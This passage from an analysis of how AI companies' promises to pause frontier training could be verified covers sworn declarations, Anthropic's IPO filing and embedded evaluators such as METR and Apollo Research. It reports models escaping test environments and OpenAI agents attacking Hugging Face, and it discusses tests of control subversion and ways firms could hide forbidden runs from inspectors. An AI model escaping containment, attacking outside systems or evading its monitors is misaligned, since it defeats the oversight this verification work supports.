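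Legal protection for people who refuse to sign a sworn declaration is patchy. Kwon and Casper found that the RAISE Act, as it stood in January 2026, protected no whistleblowers and that California's SB 53 protects some. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so a technician who runs a cluster and refuses to certify its logs might not qualify.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press (2026) describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit). The accord has no legal force, so nobody can sue a company for breaking it. But if a federal agency with authority over the subject asked a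 company whether it had kept the accord, a deliberate lie in reply could be a crime under section 1001. The government could therefore give the accord some force without a new law by assigning it to such an agency and requesting signed answers.

### Anthropic's stock-market filing

The closest thing to a sworn declaration about an AI pause is the registration statement, or S-1, that Anthropic filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic told investors in the filing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by over a month to make its weights harder to steal.

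The law on registration statements is stricter than section 906 in one respect. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and most of the directors have to sign a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that anybody meant to lie. The company has almost no defense. Individual signers can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, whereas Scrushy's prosecutors had to prove that he knew the statements he certified were false.

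This liability applies to the version in force when the SEC clears the sale. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, the October document had not yet taken effect, so Anthropic could still have amended it. On the day trading was due to begin, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the claim was still in the prospectus, the part that goes to investors.

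Anthropic also had little reason to invent the delay for this audience, because it appears among the risk factors, where companies list what could hurt the share price. thezvi thinks the company used the filing to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which makes an admission of such a sacrifice more believable.

However, the claim is much narrower than the news coverage suggested. NDTV's headline was *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, but according to the article, the filing disclosed a delay in pretraining one model. Anthropic did not deny doing reinforcement learning or pretraining anything else. If this is the delay that Amodei described on 30 November, the run was originally due to start in November, after the filing date. The statement would then be about a decision, and it would have been true on 26 October even if Anthropic had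 changed its mind and started training in December.

Section 11 is also poorly suited to verification because only investors can sue under it, and only for losses. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and EconoTimes reports that they opened 34% higher. Damages cover only a fall below the offering price, so the shares would have to drop by about a quarter from that opening before buyers could claim anything. Investors might welcome the news that Anthropic had secretly kept training. A rival that had paused in reliance on the filing could not sue under section 11 unless it had bought shares.

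Anthropic's IPO filing shows that liability can draw out facts that a company would rather not publicize. NDTV reports that the filing described previously undisclosed safety failures, in which four models got out of their test environments during sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. But such facts are easy to miss, because companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Listing everything protects the company from lawsuits even if readers overlook some of it.

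Now that Anthropic is a public company, Sarbanes-Oxley could fill part of the gap. Anthropic's first annual report should be due in early 2027, and Amodei and the chief financial officer will have to certify it. If the report stated that Anthropic had started no pretraining run above a given size before 15 January, they would be personally certifying that claim under section 302. This would require no new law, but it would not cover private developers that file no such reports.

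### Evasive answers, ignorant signers and foreign governments

The signer of a declaration can mislead a verifier with statements that are literally true. In a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich. That was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva. In 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction, holding that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. A verifier should therefore draft the declaration as a list of yes-or-no questions instead of accepting the company's wording.

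Willful ignorance does not always protect an executive from liability. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. But someone has to prove that belief, so an executive who arranges never to hear anything suspicious may be safe. The list of required steps therefore matters more than the oath.

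Rare prosecution is a harder problem to solve. A government that wants its companies to win may not want to jail their executives, and prosecutors lost the Scrushy case even with five finance chiefs cooperating. One remedy is a penalty that doesn't require proof of guilt. Under section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay their bonuses and share-sale profits from the year after the false report. In 2016 a federal appeals court confirmed that this applies even if the misconduct wasn't theirs. An AI law could make signers forfeit a year's bonus and share profits whenever a declaration turned out to be false, which would give them a reason to look for forbidden runs that their subordinates were hiding.

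A company might also choose a signer who lives abroad, where American prosecutors can't easily reach them. An agreement can require that signers live in the verifier's country and have real authority over training, and that the company put down a large deposit, which it loses if the declaration is found to be false. The deposit has to be large because it replaces the threat of prison. If cheating would gain the company $500 million and the chance of discovery is 50%, the deposit must exceed $1 billion.

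Personal liability does not work against a state, because no court will jail a government and an executive who lied on its orders can expect its protection. The only penalty for a false declaration is how other states respond. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to submit a full declaration of its weapons programs, and warned that false statements or omissions would count toward a further "material breach" of its obligations. In December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages denying that it had any banned weapons left. The denial was largely true, but Iraq could not prove it, and the governments deciding how to respond did not believe it.

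## What inside access can and cannot establish

A sworn denial is easier to believe if an outsider can compare it with the company's own records, which Iraq could not offer. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. They would check, among other things, whether the company keeps its commitments. He calls this the key step toward making any promise to slow down verifiable.

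### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the verifier asks for documents and the company sends them. A scheduled visit lets the verifier see computers and question people, but it also gives the company time to prepare. A short-notice visit gives the company only hours. With permanent presence, evaluators work inside the company and read its logs in real time. Each level in the table includes the powers of the rows above it.

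| Access | No training | No release | No internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | Confirms that the recorded jobs obey the limit. Misses jobs left out of the records. | Confirms that the contracts supplied name no unlisted recipient. Misses contracts the company holds back. | Confirms that the company had rules against use. Misses use that nobody wrote down. |
| Scheduled visits | Confirms how many chips a site has and what they are doing that day. Misses a run that the company pauses for the visit. | Confirms which models the public servers load that day. Misses weights already handed over. | Confirms who has permission to open the model. Misses use before and after the visit. |
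| Short-notice visits | Likely to catch a long run in progress. Misses a short run between visits. | Likely to catch a secret service that is still running. Misses a copy on the recipient's own network. | May catch use in progress. Misses one afternoon's use if someone has deleted the log. |
| Permanent presence with live records | Confirms what every monitored machine did. Misses undeclared computers. | Confirms who sent requests through monitored systems. Misses weights carried out on a disk, and classified rooms. | Confirms which jobs used the model and who sent them. Misses disguised purposes and unmonitored copies. |

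Documents can be enough to expose a weak argument. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using non-public material that Anthropic supplied. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophe from models automating research was very unlikely. But a reviewer who depends on the company for documents can't tell whether the company has held any back.

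OpenAI allowed scheduled visits after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits, the first lasting two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. Six days may be enough to study a known attack, but they are far too few to show that there were no others.

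Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory with as little as 12 hours' notice. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because the demand amounts to an accusation. An AI agreement could give the verifier a fixed number of visits a year, with dates and sites chosen at random, so that a visit would not imply suspicion.

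### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The deepest look inside a frontier developer so far was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR, which published its report on 5 November, asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether any bottleneck would soon slow it down.

METR saw much of what a verifier would want. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes training compute, test scores for unreleased models, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. METR also held about 15 interviews, but their agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Such gaps make an estimate of research speed less certain, but a verifier checking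 a promise to refrain could miss a breach because it falls under an excluded topic.

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed the detailed description of the data and most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. In a German version of its text, carried in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. The redactions were unusually heavy. After an earlier pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

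METR did not check any promise to refrain, and it could not have checked Anthropic's November promises, which came a month after the assessment ended. But its report shows what inside access can reveal. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three unreleased models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. If Anthropic had promised to train no frontier model that summer, those dates would have been strong evidence of a breach.

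A report that listed no new models would have been much weaker evidence of compliance. METR referred to the models by codenames Anthropic had supplied, so it was probably relying on Anthropic's account of what existed. To rule out another model, METR would have had to check the compute figures against the hours every chip had run, which was not part of its assignment.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

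Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this program is separate from the 11-week assessment. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without approval, subject to redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

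UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely, while those in the bottom tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR can explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks this was justified.

These terms are much better for a verifier than those of the 11-week assessment, but the permitted redactions could still hide a breach. If Anthropic secretly gave a withheld model to a customer, the customer's name might count as customer data, and the company's legal advice about the deal would be privileged. The agreement should therefore state that the company may never redact the existence of a breach, even if it may redact the details.

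### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessment on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if it were published before it was fixed. But a company benefits from every day that a forbidden training run stays secret, so an evaluator who finds one should be free to tell a regulator the same day and publish the details later.

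OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors, none of whom was there to check whether the company had kept a promise.

| Assessor | Task | Limit that would matter to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their makers' control; six people for four months | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can question |
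| Goodfire | Analyzing models during training to find and correct unwanted behavior | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of what assessors may receive, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The description does not mention chip-allocation records or power bills, where a verifier would look for a forbidden run. thezvi complains that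 none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish would be most damaging when verifying a promise about internal use. Its staff could see OpenAI's engineers using a forbidden model and be unable to publish this. They could include it in the unredacted report that goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that would not tell a rival whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

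The rules on talking to employees are also a serious limitation. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who wants to report a secret training run is unlikely to approach Apollo under that rule. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Assessors also cannot read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

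### Testing one claim at a time

On 30 September, Apollo Research proposed organizing embedded evaluation around specific claims that the evidence could support or refute. In its OpenAI pilot it will assess four:

- Training did not give the model a reason to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

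The claim about internal use is that something did not happen, so it is hard to verify for the same reason as a promise to refrain. Apollo's design addresses this by also testing whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The more reliably such reasoning can be detected, the stronger the evidence from finding none.

Evaluators could treat a training promise in the same way. They would test whether the logs cover every declared chip, whether any logged run exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and whether the checks would reveal a run that someone had tried to hide, rather than the broader question of whether a company is "complying with the pause". To test the checks, one executive could arrange harmless runs disguised as ordinary work, without telling the evaluators when or where. If the evaluators found 18 out of 20, their detection probability for such runs would be about 90%, although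 with so few trials it could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. This estimate would be a better basis for a finding than the assumed percentages used so far.

Evidence from conversations with employees is harder to use, because Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and thezvi's account of the terms. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but might not know what it was.

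### The bank examiners who missed the London Whale

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. These examiners can legally demand records, and obstructing them is a crime. The regulators can also order a bank to change what it does. In return, they keep most of their findings confidential. METR has roughly the opposite powers at Anthropic, since it can publish but can't compel anyone to do anything. Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for the law he proposed in November, which could give evaluators the legal powers METR lacks.

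Examiners stationed permanently at a company can miss important activity there. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. Traders in the bank's London office, including one known as the London Whale, were building up bets on credit derivatives that eventually lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation in 2013 found that the examiners learned from the press how large the positions were. The bank had told them little about the portfolio, but they had also not followed up reports of breaches of the bank's own risk limits. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had planned to examine the office responsible but never did.

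The examiners had the legal right to see everything, and the trades were on the bank's own books. A frontier developer's records are at least as hard to follow, and METR's team of six is less than a tenth the size of the examiners' team. Resident examiners may still be useful, because nobody knows how many bad trades they have deterred. But unless evaluators state what they examined, their presence and lack of adverse reports are weak evidence that a developer has paused. A report on a pause should list the clusters and dates the evaluators covered and the kinds of log they read.

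### Why an honest company might refuse

Inspections that assure a rival of a state's compliance can also give the rival a military advantage. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason arms control is rare. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its opponent is doing the same, but inspectors who see enough to confirm this may also learn where the weapons are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without endangering the inspected state. For many weapons no such level exists, so even a state that intends to comply may refuse inspection and forgo the agreement.

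Suppose an AI company values a pause by its rivals at $2 billion (an invented figure) and would have to give up secrets in exchange.

| Access | Chance of revealing a breach | Value of the secrets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20% | $0.1 billion |
| Short-notice visits | 60% | $0.5 billion |
| Permanent presence | 95% | $3 billion |

If the rivals would accept a 50% chance of detection, the company should agree to visits. If they insist on 90%, only a permanent presence will satisfy them. An honest company would refuse that because it would lose $3 billion to gain $2 billion, and its rivals couldn't distinguish its refusal from a cheating company's.

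Anthropic's October update named compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information, and a verifier would need both to check a promise about training. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. An inspection meant to confirm a slowdown could therefore help the company's competitors speed up.

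Evaluators can also leak information unintentionally. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and systematically probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A team with live access to a frontier developer would be a far more attractive target.

### Managed access and yes-or-no answers

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this trade-off through managed access, which lets the inspected party protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The inspected party may remove sensitive papers, cover displays, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing kept from inspectors is used for chemical weapons.

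Inspectors in a data center might count the chips and read the hashes but not the code. A company could disclose how many operations each project used without naming the project. Evaluators could work only on company machines in a locked room and leave with an agreed set of totals. If measures like these cut the value of the lost secrets in the example from $3 billion to $1 billion, the company would gain from accepting permanent presence.

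A stricter version releases nothing except whether the company complied. From the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment of this kind for nuclear warheads. It would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show a green light if the result met the agreed criteria and a red one if it did not, without revealing the weapon's design. They never used it in inspections. The hard part was getting each side to trust equipment the other might have tampered with.

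A program inside an AI company's data center could read the logs and report whether any run exceeded 10²⁵ operations. Both sides would inspect the program before sealing it. Its answer would be only as reliable as the logs, so someone would still have to check that they covered every chip. A plain "no" would also give the verifier nothing to follow up, whereas a person reading the logs might notice, for example, that three racks had been idle suspiciously long.

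Even yes-or-no answers can leak a lot if the verifier picks the questions as it goes along. Each answer can halve the range of possibilities, so 20 answers can identify one value among about a million. A rival could work out the exact size of the largest training run by asking whether it was above one size, then another. The agreement should fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them.

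### When a clean report deserves belief

The strength of a clean report as evidence depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a breach and then to report it. If an evaluator has a 90% chance of finding a breach but only a 70% chance of reporting what it finds, the public has a 63% chance of hearing about the breach. A reader who initially put the chance of a breach at 10% would then lower it to about 4% after a clean report, compared with about 1% if the evaluator were certain to report what it found. A clean report is almost no evidence of compliance if the company can block any unfavorable report.

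Anthropic states in its update that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR meets the usual financial standard for independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments. But companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its research, so a company could punish METR for a harsh report by not inviting it back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as a lopsided power dynamic.

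Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI had to approve its staff. Goodfire has a weaker claim to independence, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Bank supervision offers a partial remedy. The Comptroller's office is funded by fees that every national bank must pay, so no bank can cut its funding after a bad examination. An AI law could fund evaluators through a similar levy and let a regulator assign them to companies.

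Staffing also limits what evaluators can establish. At ten minutes per job, six people would need about 174 working days to read the 50,000 jobs in the earlier example of a 14-day wait. If the company registered its tests in advance and left only 2,000 jobs to read, they would need about seven. A small team can therefore support a strong finding about a narrow exemption, but not about a broad one. Evaluators could use AI to read the rest, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but they would have to measure how often the AI missed something. If the AI came from the company under inspection, they would also have to consider whether to trust it.

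An evaluator's right to publish matters most when its findings are unfavorable to the developer. The evaluator should report on fixed dates, so that outsiders notice if a report is missing. It should also be able to disclose what it asked to see but was not shown. Transluce has this right at OpenAI and plans to publish which of its requests OpenAI declined.

### Whether absence requires continuous access

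The case for continuous access is strongest when the forbidden act is short, such as an engineer's use of a withheld model for one afternoon. Inspectors who made two surprise visits on random days during a 14-day wait, and could see only what was happening on those days, would have a 14% chance of catching it. A company also controls its own records between visits. On this view, anything less than continuous access leaves gaps that a company intent on cheating will use.

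The opposing argument is that proof is unnecessary. A government that would accept a 9% risk of an undetected breach only needs evidence that brings the risk below 9%, and for a large training run, occasional checks such as weekly visits can provide it. The IAEA is willing to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, even though it doesn't station inspectors permanently at every site. Demanding continuous access may also be self-defeating, because the company may refuse and leave the verifier with no access at all.

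The second argument holds for large training runs but not for internal use, where a few visits would miss most breaches. Verifying internal use requires a continuous record, but not a permanent inspector. If the servers log every use of the model and the verifier receives a hash of the log each hour, one visit on day 15 can cover all 336 hours of the wait. A continuous record is arguably a form of continuous access, but it costs much less than a permanent team and reveals less, since the verifier only has to open a sample of it.

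Neither a permanent team of evaluators nor a perfect log can prove that a developer has complied. Continuous access eliminates the gaps between inspections, but it doesn't help evaluators find computers they don't know about, and it does little to help them recognize a forbidden job that looks like a permitted one.

Suppose that weekly visits have a 90% chance of revealing a breach on declared computers, that live records would raise this to 100%, and that other evidence has a 30% chance of revealing a breach on undeclared computers. If a company that cheated were equally likely to use either, a clean result would lower the estimated probability of a breach from 10% to 4.3% with the visits and 3.7% with the live records. But a company that had agreed to live records would be foolish to cheat on the computers they cover. If it were certain to use undeclared computers instead, a clean result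 would lower the probability only to about 7%, however good the inside access. Doubling the chance of finding a breach on undeclared computers to 60% would lower it to 4.3%. Once evaluators can see most of what happens inside a company, its rivals would gain more from a better search for undeclared computers than from more inside access.
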